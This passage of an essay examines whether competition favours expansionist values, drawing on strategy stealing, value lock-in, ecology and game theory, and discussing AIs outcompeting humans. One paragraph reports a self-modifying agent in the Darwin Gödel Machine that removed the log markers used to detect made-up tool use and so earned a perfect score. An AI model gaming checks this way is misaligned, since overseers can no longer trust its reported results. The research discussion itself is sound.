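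The example assumes that a system with modest aims can do whatever a system with expansive aims does. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, discussed this idea in *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019), in the context of a contest between humans and AI systems with goals of their own. The strategy-stealing assumption is that for any strategy such an AI could use to influence the long-run future, a group of humans of similar size has an analogous strategy that gives them about as much flexible influence, meaning influence they can decide how to use later.

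The strategy-stealing assumption takes its name from a proof in game theory. Suppose the second player had a winning strategy. The first player could then make any opening move and follow that strategy too, so both players would win, which is impossible. The proof works only for games in which an extra move never hurts. No similar proof supports the assumption about influence, which Christiano adopted for the sake of argument.

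An agent that wants to fill a galaxy with libraries and one that wants to fill it with car parks both need energy, matter and security before they can build anything, so they can follow the same plan up to the last step. Their growth rates in the replicator equation are then equal, and their shares don't change. If every agent follows the same plan in this way, competition strongly affects how agents behave during the contest but doesn't affect which values prevail.

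This view clearly doesn't hold for agents that would rather consume now than later. Christiano thought that this gives more patient agents a one-time advantage but doesn't change the basic dynamic. In the comments on his post, Wei Dai replied that a one-time loss could still take away much of the future's value, especially if people would wish, on reflection, that they had cared more about the long run. Wei Dai also doubted that people can copy a strategy too complex for them to understand. Christiano answered that people would rely on AI systems at least as capable as their rivals', with instructions as broad as gaining influence that the owner can use later.

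Impatience can set an agent back once or in every cycle, depending on when it spends. An agent that spends half its wealth at the start and reinvests the rest at 2 percent per cycle will always have half of what it could have had. An agent that spends half a percent of its wealth in every cycle grows at 1.5 percent, so its holdings halve about every 141 cycles relative to those of rivals growing at 2 percent.

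*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) models a case in which spending does continue. Several AIs each give part of their resources to humans and grow in proportion to what they keep. All of them care about humans to some degree, but each would prefer that another AI do the giving. If even one AI with some resources cares little enough, the human share falls to a low level in finite time. The more generous AIs could copy that AI's strategy only by giving up their spending on humans.

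### Locusts and other exceptions

In July 2025 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith gave a talk in San Francisco on whether good values can survive competition, and much of it concerned how strategy stealing might fail. Carlsmith set aside contests in which everybody loses by their own standards, as when two countries build huge arsenals out of fear of each other, though both would rather spend the money on something else. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi uses the term "evolutionary future" for a world that competition takes in a direction almost no one would have chosen, and cites the rise of agriculture as a past change of this kind.

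Foresight alone doesn't prevent wasteful competition, since each side may see the waste coming and still do best by joining in. But strategy stealing can hold throughout, because both sides waste resources at the same rate and neither gains on the other. Both would benefit from an agreement to stop, and Carlsmith is fairly optimistic that better technology will make such agreements easier.

The harder cases are those in which certain values are themselves a handicap. Carlsmith's main example is a "locust-like" value system, which values only growing and consuming resources as fast as possible. Suppose burning an entire galaxy made the trip to the next one 1 percent faster. Agents that want libraries or car parks won't burn the galaxy, because they need it to put them in. The locusts will therefore reach each new galaxy first, with a growing lead. The other agents can't copy them without destroying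 what they were competing for. An agreement to slow down wouldn't help either, because the locusts don't regard the burning as waste.

Carlsmith's locusts behave much like Hanson's colonists at the leading edge. The locusts would probably have to be very intelligent to build spacecraft and deal with clever opponents. If all sides plan well, planning itself gives nobody an advantage, and selection can act on the difference that remains, which is in their values.

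Carlsmith lists other handicaps closer to ordinary life. An agent may refuse to lie or steal, or may find that the most effective strategy involves suffering it can't accept. It may have to protect fragile creatures such as biological humans, or it may stop to think while less careful rivals go ahead.

How much these cases matter depends on which rivals actually turn up. Carlsmith concedes that it is a bit of a cheat to choose a rival's values after looking for one's own weak points, since almost any values will be at a disadvantage against some conceivable others. The locusts' advantage also depends on facts about physics that nobody knows yet. Burning a galaxy might not make the next trip any faster, and if whoever arrives first can defend a galaxy with few resources, the locusts can win the race for unclaimed galaxies but can't easily displace anyone. Carlsmith thinks the assumption may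 well be false in important ways, so he also considers limits on competition.

### Fixing the values of successors

An agent that saves now and spends later needs its later self, or its heirs, to want the same things. Founders of companies and colonial empires have often had successors who wanted something else. If agents could fix their successors' values, then values might "decouple" from competition. Agents would compete as hard as they had to, and the winners would still have their original values.

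Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue in *AGI and lock-in* (2022) that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the full range of human mental abilities, would make it feasible for an institution to preserve its values. The institution could store a detailed record of those values, or a whole mind that holds them, in many places and use error correction to keep the copies exact. When it faced a difficult decision, it could start a fresh copy of the original mind and ask for its judgement. It could also ask many copies with slightly different experiences and take a majority vote, which would cancel out random drift.

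*Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, adds that most new minds will probably be designed, so their makers can choose their preferences. Existing people might also live indefinitely or edit their own preferences. Values would then no longer change merely because one generation replaces another.

These proposals explain how a civilisation could keep its values, but not how it could keep up with rivals at the same time. *AGI and lock-in* gives several conditions under which the world's values might stabilise by default. One is that AI systems are equally good at acquiring resources and other useful things whatever their final goals. This is very close to the strategy-stealing assumption, so the prospect of stable values doesn't independently support that assumption.

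A system that tests every copy before releasing it will also multiply more slowly than one that releases copies without checking their values. Even a small lasting difference in growth would shrink the careful systems' share, just as it shrank the holders' share. The gains from carelessness are limited, because a lineage whose copies change their values at random doesn't preserve its carelessness either. Selection may therefore favour some intermediate degree of stability. Near unclaimed resources it probably favours less stability, since arriving quickly matters more there.

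In a December 2025 keynote (*Transcript of Beren Millidge's Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop*), the AI researcher Beren Millidge objected to treating human values as an arbitrary set of specifications, since they evolved under Malthusian competition. That is some reason to expect competition to keep shaping values. But the evidence comes from creatures that could not choose their descendants' minds, while the proposals for fixing values concern agents that could.

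Hanson raises a different doubt in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, that even a power that dominated Earth for a very long time would have to compete with alien civilisations in roughly a billion years. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman also make an exception for aliens, and a billion years would still be a long time for values to remain stable. Decoupling looks most feasible for a single power without serious rivals, because every precaution a power takes among rivals puts it at some disadvantage.

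### Learning compared with selection

Behaviour can change quickly even while values stay fixed, and the foresight view depends on behaviour changing before selection has had time to act. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) compares how fast a population recovers when its environment changes. Under Darwinian evolution, individuals keep the behaviour they inherit, and only the shares of the different types change. Under Lamarckian evolution, individuals also learn and pass on what they have learned. Under agent-directed evolution, they also generate variants of their own behaviour, decide how many to try, and keep the best one.

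Each individual in the model chooses between two actions, which one can picture as planting for a wet year or for a dry one. A year is wet with probability *p*, which has nothing to do with the earlier uses of that letter. Individuals that planted for the right weather have *m* offspring each, and the others have none. If a fraction *f* of a lineage plants for wet weather, the lineage's size changes by a factor of *mf* in a wet year and *m*(1 − *f*) in a dry one. Its expected logarithmic growth is

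$$I_p(f) = \log m + p\log f + (1-p)\log(1-f),$$

which is highest when *f* = *p*. The best lineage matches its planting to the odds. If most years are wet, planting only for wet weather would pay off in most of them, but the first dry year would wipe the lineage out.

A lineage with any other *f* grows more slowly than the best one. Its shortfall per generation, *L*, is

$$L = p\log(p/f) + (1-p)\log\bigl((1-p)/(1-f)\bigr).$$

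This is the relative entropy, or Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure in information theory of how badly one probability distribution stands in for another. For example, if four years in five are wet but a lineage still plants half and half, then *p* = 0.8, *f* = 0.5 and the loss is

$$0.8\log 1.6 + 0.2\log 0.4 \approx 0.376 - 0.183 = 0.193.$$

In a typical generation, the lineage therefore loses about 17.5 percent relative to one with the best behaviour. If one individual in a million starts with the best behaviour, its descendants need about 72 generations to match everyone else in number, since log(1,000,000) divided by 0.193 is about 72. Lo and Zhao call this delay the seed penalty. If no individual starts with the best behaviour, it never appears, because the model has no mutation.

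An ordinary lineage that learns avoids the wait by closing a fraction λ of the gap between *f* and *p* in every generation. If λ is 0.2, *f* rises from 0.5 to 0.56 in the first generation, to about 0.61 in the second, and to about 0.77 by the tenth. By then the loss is only about 0.003 per generation, even if no lineage started with the best behaviour.

Search speeds this up further. In the agent-directed version, each variant closes a random part of the gap, up to some maximum, and an external evaluator picks the best variant for further learning. Lo and Zhao simulated a case in which *p* changes from 0.4 to 0.6, one individual in 10,000 is already adapted, λ is 0.1 and a variant can close at most half of the gap. Cutting the loss to 1 percent of its initial value took about 145 generations under Darwinian evolution and 22 under Lamarckian. Agents that tried one variant per generation needed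 6.2 generations, and those that tried ten needed 3.9.

In the long run, Lamarckian evolution is sure to be faster than Darwinian evolution only if λ is greater than 1 − e<sup>−Δ</sup>, where Δ is the initial loss per generation. In the example of the wet years, this threshold is 17.5 percent. With weaker learning, the population's final approach to the best behaviour can be slower than with no learning at all, because slow learners improve just enough to avoid being outgrown and the best lineage never completely takes over.

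The model supports the claim about speed but provides little evidence about expansion, because its learners adjust to the weather and never predict a rival. Lo and Zhao also assume that every attempt at improvement goes in the right direction, so they measure the speed of good learning.

### Faster search toward the wrong target

Lo and Zhao then drop that last assumption. The evaluator now has the wrong target, but the agents' number of offspring still depends on the actual weather. By the evaluator's measure, the agents improve exactly as fast as before, and trying more variants still helps. But they converge on the evaluator's target and stay there, so trying more variants only gets them to the wrong behaviour sooner.

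When the evaluator is nearly right, the agents lose less, but selection takes much longer to remove the loss. Suppose the evaluator favours 0.7 when the best value is 0.8. The agents end up with a permanent loss of about 0.026 per generation. Selection still favours any lineage that plants at 0.8, but the advantage is so small that the descendants of one individual in a million need more than 500 generations to make up half the population, up from 72.

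Lo and Zhao cite a case from the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system in which AI agents modify their own code. One evaluation relied on markers in the agents' logs to detect made-up tool use. A descendant agent got a perfect score by removing the markers.

The theorem limits what foresight can explain, because good planning only brings a system closer to whatever its evaluator rewards. If a retail chain's managers judge success by floor space, they will add it quickly, even if smaller shops earn more. Planning would then explain much of the chain's expansion, even though being large gave it no advantage, and the market could take a long time to correct it.

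### How far ahead the target reaches

Foresight can't explain why systems without it expand. The toads at the Australian front and the seeds in Hamilton and May's model don't predict their rivals, yet they spread. Among systems that do plan, expansion depends heavily on how far into the future their targets extend.

Short planning horizons leave more room for defence than for growth. If a machine brings in 2 percent of its price every cycle, it pays for itself after 50 cycles. A planner that cares only about the next 30 would lose by buying it, unless it could resell the machine. Discounting has a similar effect. If a planner values each cycle 3 percent less than the one before, a unit that grows to 1.02 by the next cycle is worth only about 0.99 today, so the planner does better to spend it now. Either planner may still guard against a theft in the next cycle, because that loss would come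 soon enough to matter to it.

How far a system expands also depends on the size of its target. Omohundro's chess robot tries to win as many games as possible, which has no upper bound. A thermostat with foresight might instead aim to keep one room at twenty degrees for ten years. If it expects rivals to buy up the fuel, it has a reason to store enough for ten winters and some extra in case of trouble. More fuel than that adds almost nothing to its chances and still has to be stored, so its expansion has a limit. The limit is higher if the rivals are hard to predict, and it can keep rising if their own stores look threatening, as happens with states that anticipate attack.

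Predicting how rivals will respond can also give a system a reason not to acquire more. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* counts the responses that acquisition provokes among its disadvantages, and a good planner will do the same. For example, a farmer who expects three neighbours to defend a fourth has little to gain from seizing the fourth's field.

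## The view that competition can reward frugality, fixed borders or restraint

Selection favours the type with the highest growth rate, but the replicator equation does not imply that this type takes more than the others. The grower in the earlier example gained a steady 2 percent per cycle, but real growth rates usually change because they depend on how much of a resource is left, how rivals respond and the state of the neighbourhood. People who doubt that competition leads to expansion point to cases where these changes favour a type that can live on little, fights only for what it already owns, or leaves some of its food uneaten.

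### Living on the least

Suppose several types of plankton share a tank and depend on one nutrient, present at level *R*. Each type grows faster when there is more of the nutrient, up to some maximum. A standard model of this is

$$\frac{dN_i}{dt} = N_i\left(\frac{r_i R}{k_i + R} - m\right),$$

where $N_i$ is the amount of type *i*, $r_i$ is its maximum growth rate, and *m* is the rate at which it is lost through death or washing out. The half-saturation constant $k_i$ is the nutrient level at which growth reaches half its maximum. The type holds steady when the bracket equals zero, which happens at

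$$R_i^* = \frac{m\,k_i}{r_i - m}.$$

A type increases when the nutrient is above that type's *R\** and declines when it is below. A type living alone therefore multiplies until it has drawn the nutrient down to its own *R\**. A type with a lower *R\** can still grow at that point, and its growth pushes the nutrient below the level the first type needs. Eventually only the type with the lowest *R\** remains. The ecologist Tilman (1980) based a general theory of competition on this kind of reasoning and extended a classification of resources from microeconomics.

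For example, suppose both types in a tank have a loss rate of 0.5. A fast type has a maximum rate of 2 and a half-saturation constant of 9, so its *R\** is 3. A frugal type has a maximum rate of 1 and a half-saturation constant of 1, so its *R\** is 1. Their growth rates, after losses, are as follows:

| Nutrient level | Fast type | Frugal type |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | +0.88 | +0.45 |
| 7 | +0.38 | +0.38 |
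| 3 | 0 | +0.25 |
| 1 | −0.30 | 0 |

In a fresh tank, with the nutrient at level 20, the fast type grows almost twice as fast as the frugal one. It loses this advantage once the nutrient falls below 7, and at 3 it stops growing while the frugal type continues. When the level is close to 1, the fast type's numbers halve about every 2.3 units of time.

The frugal type wins only if the nutrient stays scarce for long enough. If the tank were repeatedly refilled, so that the nutrient level jumped between 20 and 1, the fast type would gain ground as long as the level was at 20 more than about 41 percent of the time. *Spatial Structure, Transmission Modes and the Evolution of Viral Exploitation Strategies* describes a similar reversal in phage λ, a virus that infects bacteria. In well-mixed laboratory epidemics, more virulent strains did better at first, when uninfected bacteria were abundant. As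 infection became common, selection favoured strains that lie dormant in their hosts.

When there are several resources, the theory predicts that the winner depends on the ratios in which the environment supplies them, so different types can win in different places. Brauer, Stomp and Huisman (2012) note that this prediction has a solid mathematical basis and that researchers have tested it extensively in tightly controlled experiments.

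### Frugal individuals in growing numbers

One can reply that the frugal type expands too. Suppose the inflowing water would keep the tank at 20 units of nutrient if it held no plankton, the outflow removes plankton and unused nutrient at the same rate, and a million cells of either type contain one unit. The fast type alone would settle at 17 million cells and leave 3 units unused, while the frugal type settles at 19 million and leaves 1. Because frugal cells can survive at lower nutrient levels, they multiply until they have used up more of the nutrient than the fast type could.

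This seems right, and it limits what we can conclude from the *R\** rule. Competition in the tank favours a type that fills the habitat and takes more of the supply, even though it doesn't favour greedier individuals. That is expansion in the number of copies, and it fits Lotka's expectation that selection raises the total energy flow through living things.

A low *R\** also differs from low consumption, because the formula doesn't include how much nutrient each cell uses up. If every million frugal cells needed four units instead of one, fewer than 5 million of them could live in the tank, but they would still drive out the 17 million fast cells. Claessen's *Interspecific competition* states that, in general, *R\** determines the outcome, not population size at equilibrium. Biology as Poetry's *Microbial Cooperation* adds that a wasteful organism can drive efficient ones to extinction if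 it grows faster or takes up the resource better when it is scarce. So "frugal" here means able to survive on a low level of the resource, even if the organism wastes what it gets.

### Hawks, Doves and owners

Taking more can also fail because rivals fight back. John Maynard Smith and George Price studied this in the 1970s with what became the Hawk-Dove game. Two animals of the same species compete for something worth *V*. A Hawk fights until it wins or is injured, and a Dove retreats if the other animal attacks. Two Doves share the prize. When two Hawks meet, each has an even chance of winning *V* or losing *C* through injury.

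Let *V* be 2 and *C* be 6. The average payoffs to the animal named on the left are then:

| | Against a Hawk | Against a Dove |
|---|---|---|
| Hawk | (2 − 6)/2 = −2 | 2 |
| Dove | 0 | 1 |

A single Hawk among Doves gets 2 from every meeting while the Doves get 1, so Hawks spread. As they become common, they meet each other more often and get hurt. If a fraction *h* of the population are Hawks, a Hawk averages

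$$-2h + 2(1-h) = 2 - 4h$$

and a Dove averages 1 − *h*. These are equal when *h* is one third, and selection pushes the population back to that mixture from either side.

In general, the stable share of Hawks is *V*/*C*, as long as the loss from injury (*C*) is greater than the value of the prize (*V*). In an example from Memorial University's *Evolutionary Game Theory*, with the same prize and a loss from injury of 10, only 20 percent are Hawks. Aggression therefore spreads only until Hawks reach the stable share. It still makes everybody worse off, since the average payoff at one third Hawks is two thirds, compared with 1 in a population of Doves.

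When one animal already owns the contested site, each animal can follow a conditional rule, which is to fight like a Hawk if it is the owner and retreat like a Dove if it is the intruder. Maynard Smith named this rule "Bourgeois", according to a teaching page from the College of the Holy Cross.

Suppose every animal follows the Bourgeois rule and is the owner in half of its contests. It gets 2 as an owner and 0 as an intruder, for an average of 1. A Hawk in this population also gets 2 as an owner, but it averages −2 as an intruder because it has to fight, so its overall average is 0. A Dove gets 0 as an intruder and 1 as an owner, because it has to share, for an average of one half. Neither can spread, so the population still consists of animals that are ready to defend their own sites but don't try to take others'.

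The mathematics doesn't explain why owners in particular should win. The University of Helsinki's *Evolution and the Theory of Games* (2011) shows that the opposite rule, to attack as an intruder and retreat as an owner, is stable under the same condition. Maynard Smith's example was a social spider that leaves its hiding place when another spider enters. Such cases seem to be rare, while animals often leave the first finder of something valuable unchallenged. One explanation is that two animals following the opposite rule would waste time swapping places if they met repeatedly.

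Animals stop deferring to owners when the prize outweighs the injury. If the prize is worth 8 and an injury subtracts 6, a Hawk among Bourgeois animals averages 1 as an intruder and 8 as an owner, or 4.5 overall, while the Bourgeois animals average 4. An animal with no site may well be in this position, because if it can't breed without one, an injury is a small loss by comparison.

The Bourgeois rule also protects only what somebody already owns. Holders would keep what they have, but their share of the total could shrink because growers could still take whatever is unclaimed.

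### When a territory is worth defending

In the Hawk-Dove game, the contested site is a fixed prize, but many animals can choose how much land to defend. In 1964 the ecologist Jerram Brown proposed that an animal should defend a territory only if it gains more from it than it loses by defending it. Biologists call this condition economic defendability.

A simple model shows how this can fix a border. Suppose a territory of area *A* gives its owner a benefit of 10*A*/(*A* + 2), so that each extra piece of land adds less than the one before, and suppose defence costs *c* per unit of area. The owner does best where the last piece of land brings in exactly what it costs to defend, at

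$$A = \sqrt{20/c} - 2.$$

If *c* is 1, the best area is about 2.5. If more intruders arrive and *c* rises to 3, the best area shrinks to about 0.6. If *c* is 5 or more, no territory is worth defending. More competition therefore leads to smaller territories in this model.

The limit on territory size exists because the owner has less and less use for additional land. This is true of an animal that can eat only so much, but a system that reinvests everything may value the hundredth unit of land as much as the first. Defence can also take less effort per unit of area as a territory grows. Doubling the radius of a round territory quadruples its area but only doubles the length of its border. If the effort depends mainly on the border's length, a system that can use more land should keep expanding, at least until it meets a neighbour that can resist. Between states, further expansion then depends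 largely on whether attacking is easier than defending.

### Viruses that leave hosts uninfected

Some organisms hold back even when nothing resists them. In 2006 Benjamin Kerr and colleagues published an experiment with the bacterium *Escherichia coli* and T4, a virus that has to kill bacteria to reproduce. They distributed both across a large network of small populations, each in its own well on a laboratory plate. The populations in individual wells reliably died out, but at different times, so bacteria and viruses could persist in the network as a whole by migrating to other wells.

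In one treatment, migrants came only from neighbouring wells, and in the other they could come from anywhere in the network. The viruses evolved in different directions, which the researchers called "prudent" and "rapacious". Rapacious viruses displaced prudent ones when both had access to the same bacteria, but prudent viruses were more productive on their own. Prudent viruses came to dominate where migration was local, and rapacious ones evolved where it was unrestricted.

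*The adaptive evolution of virulence*, a review of theory and experiments, explains why local spread has this effect. A virulent parasite that also spreads quickly soon infects every host nearby, leaving most infected hosts with only infected neighbours. The whole cluster may then die out before the parasite reaches new hosts. A milder parasite still has healthy hosts around it. If parasites can travel far, the virulent one can avoid this problem by infecting hosts elsewhere.

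Other viruses have evolved lower infectivity in similar conditions. In *Fitness benefits of low infectivity in a spatially structured population of bacteriophages*, Krone, Roychoudhury and colleagues (2014) studied viruses from a line that had lived for 550 generations on agar plates, where they could spread only gradually. A single change in the virus's shell protein made it attach to bacteria more slowly, without changing how long it took to burst its host or how many new viruses came out. They concluded that slower attachment was an advantage in this environment.

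*Fast-killing parasites can be favoured in spatially structured populations* (Leggett, Wild and colleagues, 2017) tested strains of another virus that took about 29 or 37 minutes to kill a bacterium. The faster strains competed better inside a shared host but spread less well to new ones. After about 20 virus generations with scarce hosts, fast killing had won, whether each well had started with one strain or two. Slower killing evolved only where hosts were easier to find and each well had started with a single strain.

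Leggett and colleagues explain that a virus can avoid using up its hosts in more than one way. Killing quickly also reduces transmission, so it can be just as "prudent" as killing slowly, and it helps the virus compete with rivals in the same cell. They add that their starting strains limited the possible outcomes, because the strains with low transmission also killed quickly. Still, the experiment shows that selection for slower spread doesn't have to reduce the harm to each host.

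### Shorter lives on a crowded grid

*Programed Death is Favored by Natural Selection in Spatial Systems* (Werfel, Ingber and Bar-Yam, 2015) describes a computer model in which organisms can evolve a form of restraint, dying early, even though an early death doesn't help them have more offspring.

The model is a grid on which every site is empty, holds a resource, or holds a consumer living on a resource. Resources spread into empty neighbouring sites. In each time step, a consumer reproduces into a neighbouring resource site with probability *p* and uses up its own resource with probability *v*, which kills the consumer and leaves the site empty. It can also die of internal causes with probability *q*, leaving behind a resource that another consumer can use. Werfel and colleagues call a consumer with *q* = 0 immortal, meaning that it dies only when it uses up its resource.

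If everything on the grid were thoroughly mixed, the *R\** rule would apply. Leaving aside an optional cost of reproduction, a type of consumer would hold steady when resources made up a fraction

$$\frac{v + q}{4p}$$

of all sites, because each site has four neighbours. The type with the lowest value would win, so immortal consumers would always beat mortal ones that reproduce at the same rate.

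The simulations on the grid gave the opposite result. Longer-lived consumers sometimes did better for hundreds of generations, but they gradually used up the resources around them. Their descendants inherited the depleted areas and eventually lost to shorter-lived consumers from areas with more resources. When Werfel and colleagues let *p* and *q* mutate, *q* settled above zero. They also placed single immortal consumers in mortal populations several million times, and none took over, although single mortal consumers sometimes took over immortal populations.

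The result held under many changes to the model, including sexual reproduction, gradual ageing, and letting consumers slow down when food is short, but it is still a result about simulated organisms. Most biologists explain ageing as a by-product of weak selection late in life. A follow-up paper, *Theory and associated phenomenology for intrinsic mortality arising from natural selection* (Werfel, Ingber and Bar-Yam, 2017), cites observations that are hard to reconcile with this view. The model makes it plausible that selection could favour shorter lives directly, but it can't establish that this is why animals age.

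Like the frugal plankton, the mortal consumers expand as a lineage, even though each individual limits its own life. In one successful invasion, their region grew outward like a circle whose radius increased at a constant rate, until they had replaced the immortals across the whole grid.

### What mixing does to restraint

Restraint can win in Kerr's experiment and in Werfel's model because overuse harms an exploiter's own neighbourhood, where its descendants will probably live. Mixing weakens this link, since a rapacious virus that can reach any well leaves the one it ruined and takes bacteria that a prudent virus had spared. In Werfel's model, consumers evolve longer lifespans as they send their offspring farther, and with enough mixing, selection no longer eliminates immortal consumers. Selection also stops eliminating them if resources are practically unlimited, because overuse then leaves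 their descendants no worse off.

Staying in one place isn't enough by itself for competition to reward restraint. Nahum, Harding and Kerr, in *Evolution of Restraint in a Structured Rock–Paper–Scissors Community*, tested this with three strains of *E. coli*. A poison-producing strain kills a sensitive strain, the sensitive strain outgrows a resistant one, and the resistant strain outgrows the producer. If the resistant bacteria grow faster, they displace more of the producers. The sensitive bacteria can then spread and displace the resistant ones. Fast growth therefore makes a patch of resistant bacteria more likely to disappear.

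The researchers kept all three strains together under local or unrestricted migration, and also kept the resistant strain alone under local migration. They then had the evolved resistant bacteria compete against their ancestor. The bacteria from the full community with local migration were the weakest competitors, which suggests that they had evolved to grow more slowly. The resistant bacteria were stronger competitors after unrestricted migration, and also after living alone, where fast growth did not harm the patch.

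Nahum and colleagues also ran simulations in which, at the start of every cycle, they shuffled the wells that held only resistant bacteria. Faster growth evolved in these runs than when the wells stayed in place. Shuffling separated the fast growers from the neighbours that would have replaced them.

A moving frontier can undermine restraint much as mixing does, because organisms at the front can leave before they suffer from the damage they cause. Selection may even favour such movement, as it does in Hamilton and May's model of seed dispersal. Restraint is therefore most secure where something outside the organisms' control keeps them from moving far.

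### Competition that produces cooperation

In the December 2025 keynote, Millidge argued more broadly that competition can preserve things people value. The talk partly responded to Scott Alexander's essay *Meditations on Moloch*. As Millidge describes it, Alexander worries that AIs can copy themselves and spread so quickly that competition among them becomes extremely harsh. Their original values would then disappear, leaving only AIs that maximise their own power and reproduction.

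Millidge's first piece of evidence against this is plankton. They compete fiercely in an ocean that is much the same everywhere, yet no single superior species has replaced the rest. This is partly because energy spent on one ability isn't available for another, so organisms specialise. When one species becomes very successful, others also come under pressure to evolve ways of countering it, which reduces its advantage. Millidge compares this to people banding together against someone who is taking over. But this is evidence of variety rather than restraint, since every one of those species still multiplies as far as its food and enemies allow.

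Millidge argues that a group whose members cooperate is much stronger than the same individuals fighting each other. On this view, affection and kindness evolved because they make cooperation possible, and anger evolved because it leads people to punish cheats. Other social animals have similar drives, so Millidge thinks a society of competing AIs might also develop values we would recognise.

Millidge expects this only under certain conditions. The agents need roughly equal power, so that a coalition can restrain any one of them. They must be able to gain from trade, communicate well, and remember how others have behaved, because cheating is advantageous if two agents never meet again. Their computing power must also be limited, because an agent that could work out exactly when to betray others for its own benefit would have no use for a general rule against stealing.

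AIs might not meet several of these conditions. One of them could become much more powerful than the rest, although Millidge points out that being stronger than any single rival is very different from being stronger than all of them together. An AI that wants only paper clips has little to trade with one that wants only staplers. AIs might also merge instead of cooperating, or read each other's thoughts so well that cheating becomes impossible. Millidge thinks such transparency could lead to more cooperation than humans manage, but without many of the values humans developed to deal with cheats.

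One commenter on the published transcript accepted that machines might develop trust, reputation and coalitions but saw no reason to expect these to include humans. The commenter observed that corporations already keep agreements with each other, but a world containing only corporations would be dead. Another commenter noted that humans cooperate mainly with others of similar power and have treated other animals very differently. Millidge's condition of roughly equal power implies much the same.

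Another objection is that caring about a friend differs from acting friendly because it is useful. People easily drop habits that stop being useful, and an AI that cooperates only out of habit or calculation could drop its allies just as easily. Competition might then preserve friendly behaviour while it is useful, but not friendship. The difference matters once one side becomes strong enough to do without the other.

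One participant also denied that any natural force, including competition, systematically produces goodness. Another agreed that competition doesn't always produce it, but argued that it can and that it did in human evolution.

Cooperating systems may still grow large, even if Millidge is right about cooperation. In the talk, Millidge asks why no ancient empire conquered the whole world, given that conquered land pays for more troops, and answers that large empires are hard to manage, because a general may decide to become pharaoh and officials may keep the taxes. An AI that could send a copy of itself in place of the general would avoid much of this difficulty, unless the copies began to reproduce for their own benefit, as cancer cells do in a body. Better cooperation of this kind would remove one of the main limits on how large a single system can grow.

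## Systems that grow without reproducing: reserves, rivals and states

Some systems grow without reproducing. An empire can conquer territory and a company can buy its competitors, while the number of empires or companies stays the same or falls. Lewontin's conditions refer to parents and offspring, so it isn't obvious that selection can favour expansion in systems that have neither. If it can't, something else must explain large states and firms, and foresight is the obvious candidate.

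### Sorting by survival

A population of things that never reproduce can still change, because some last longer than others. Toman and Flegr (2017), in *Stability-based sorting*, give the example of snowflakes in a snow cover. New flakes keep landing, the fragile ones soon disappear, and the durable ones pile up, although no flake inherits anything from earlier ones.

Toman and Flegr treat natural selection as a special case of this process. A snowflake lasts through static stability, meaning it is unlikely to perish or turn into something else. A strain of bacteria lasts through dynamic stability, meaning it makes copies faster than they perish, even if each cell is short-lived.

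Dynamic stability is the only kind that amplifies success. A successful bacterium leaves more descendants, so the next generation contains more cells like it. A durable snowflake doesn't affect which flakes form later, so the snow that falls in the tenth hour has the same mix of durable and fragile flakes as in the first.

Sorting by survival can work against expansion. Toman and Flegr suggest that it may preserve populations whose members breed less when crowded, because populations that don't are more likely to die out. They also point out that the human brain, which allowed people to dominate the Earth, might end the species early through war, a failed experiment or a virus that spreads in dense populations, in which case species with less capable brains would outlast us.

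The philosopher Frédéric Bouchard connects persistence with growth. In *Causal Processes, Fitness, and the Differential Persistence of Lineages* (2008), he proposed that biologists could assess fitness by how well lineages persist. His best-known example is the quaking aspen, Pando's species. *Evolution by means of natural selection without reproduction* (Papale, 2021) discusses this example at length. An aspen's roots carry nutrients to its new trunks, so a grove can occupy ground faster than other species can.

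Papale replies that the trunks reproduce even if the grove does not. Some trunks send up more trunks like themselves than others do, so ordinary selection can act inside a single grove. But the grove has also grown and crowded out its neighbours, which on Bouchard's account is part of why it lasts. Sorting by survival can therefore favour expansion whenever larger systems last longer.

### What survivors can accumulate

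Many biologists and philosophers consider sorting by survival too weak to explain much. If nothing reproduces and nothing new arrives, a population can only shrink. As Papale explains, it will probably die out before any member has accumulated several useful changes. Survival can explain why one trait became more common than another, but it can't easily explain how a complicated trait arose.

Zhang and Li (2025), in *Defending the Importance of Lineage-Forming Reproduction in Evolution by Natural Selection*, report that defenders of the standard view generally accept a weak form of selection, in which things that last longer come to make up a larger share of the population. The dispute is about whether complex adaptations such as eyes require reproduction, and Zhang and Li think they do. Toman and Flegr concede much of this, since they expect sorting to produce only traits that require one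 or two changes.

Arthur shows how much depends on keeping earlier successes. Suppose a lock has 23 letter wheels and opens on one phrase. Someone who spins all the wheels once a second would need about 10<sup>25</sup> years to hit the phrase. If each wheel stays put once it shows the right letter, the phrase appears in about ten minutes. A large population is a poor substitute for this kind of memory. A billion random tries on each of a billion locks would be expected to produce a phrase of only about 12 letters.

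The lock that keeps its correct letters is a single object with no offspring. Arthur concludes that one system can build up adaptations if its features vary at random, some of its states last longer than others, and useful changes don't disappear faster than new ones can build on them. A set of sieves that lets only the smallest beads through doesn't meet these conditions, because the beads never change. In *Does Gaia Need to Be Darwinized?*, Arthur and Wilkinson (2026) make a similar point about the biologist W. Ford Doolittle's attempt to explain how the Earth's biosphere regulates itself by selection for persistence. They consider it almost a tautology that survivors have properties that enable survival, but think the idea gains explanatory power if the survivors also change.

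The objection is weaker than it looks when applied to expansion. A larger reserve is a very simple trait, so sorting could favour it without building anything complex. But governing a large territory requires tax collectors, roads, courts and an army that obeys orders. Arthur's argument suggests that a state could acquire these one at a time if it lasts long enough and keeps the ones that work.

### Reserves against random losses

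Larger systems should last longer if they can absorb more losses. To see how much a reserve helps, suppose a system gains one unit with probability 0.55 in each round and loses one with probability 0.45. The gains and losses come from something like the weather, so their probabilities don't depend on how much the system has. The system is ruined if it ever reaches zero.

Let *r* be the chance that the system ever falls one unit below its present level. It can lose a unit at once, or it can gain a unit and later fall by two, which has probability *r*². Therefore

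$$r = 0.45 + 0.55\,r^2.$$

The solutions are 1 and 0.45/0.55, and the smaller one is correct when gains are more likely than losses. A system with *k* units has to fall by one unit *k* times to reach zero, so its chance of ruin is

$$\left(\frac{0.45}{0.55}\right)^k.$$

This is about 13 percent for a reserve of 10 and 2 percent for a reserve of 20. Increasing the reserve from 10 to 20 removes more than eleven percentage points of risk. Going from 20 to 30 removes about one and a half points, and going from 30 to 40 removes only about a fifth of a point.

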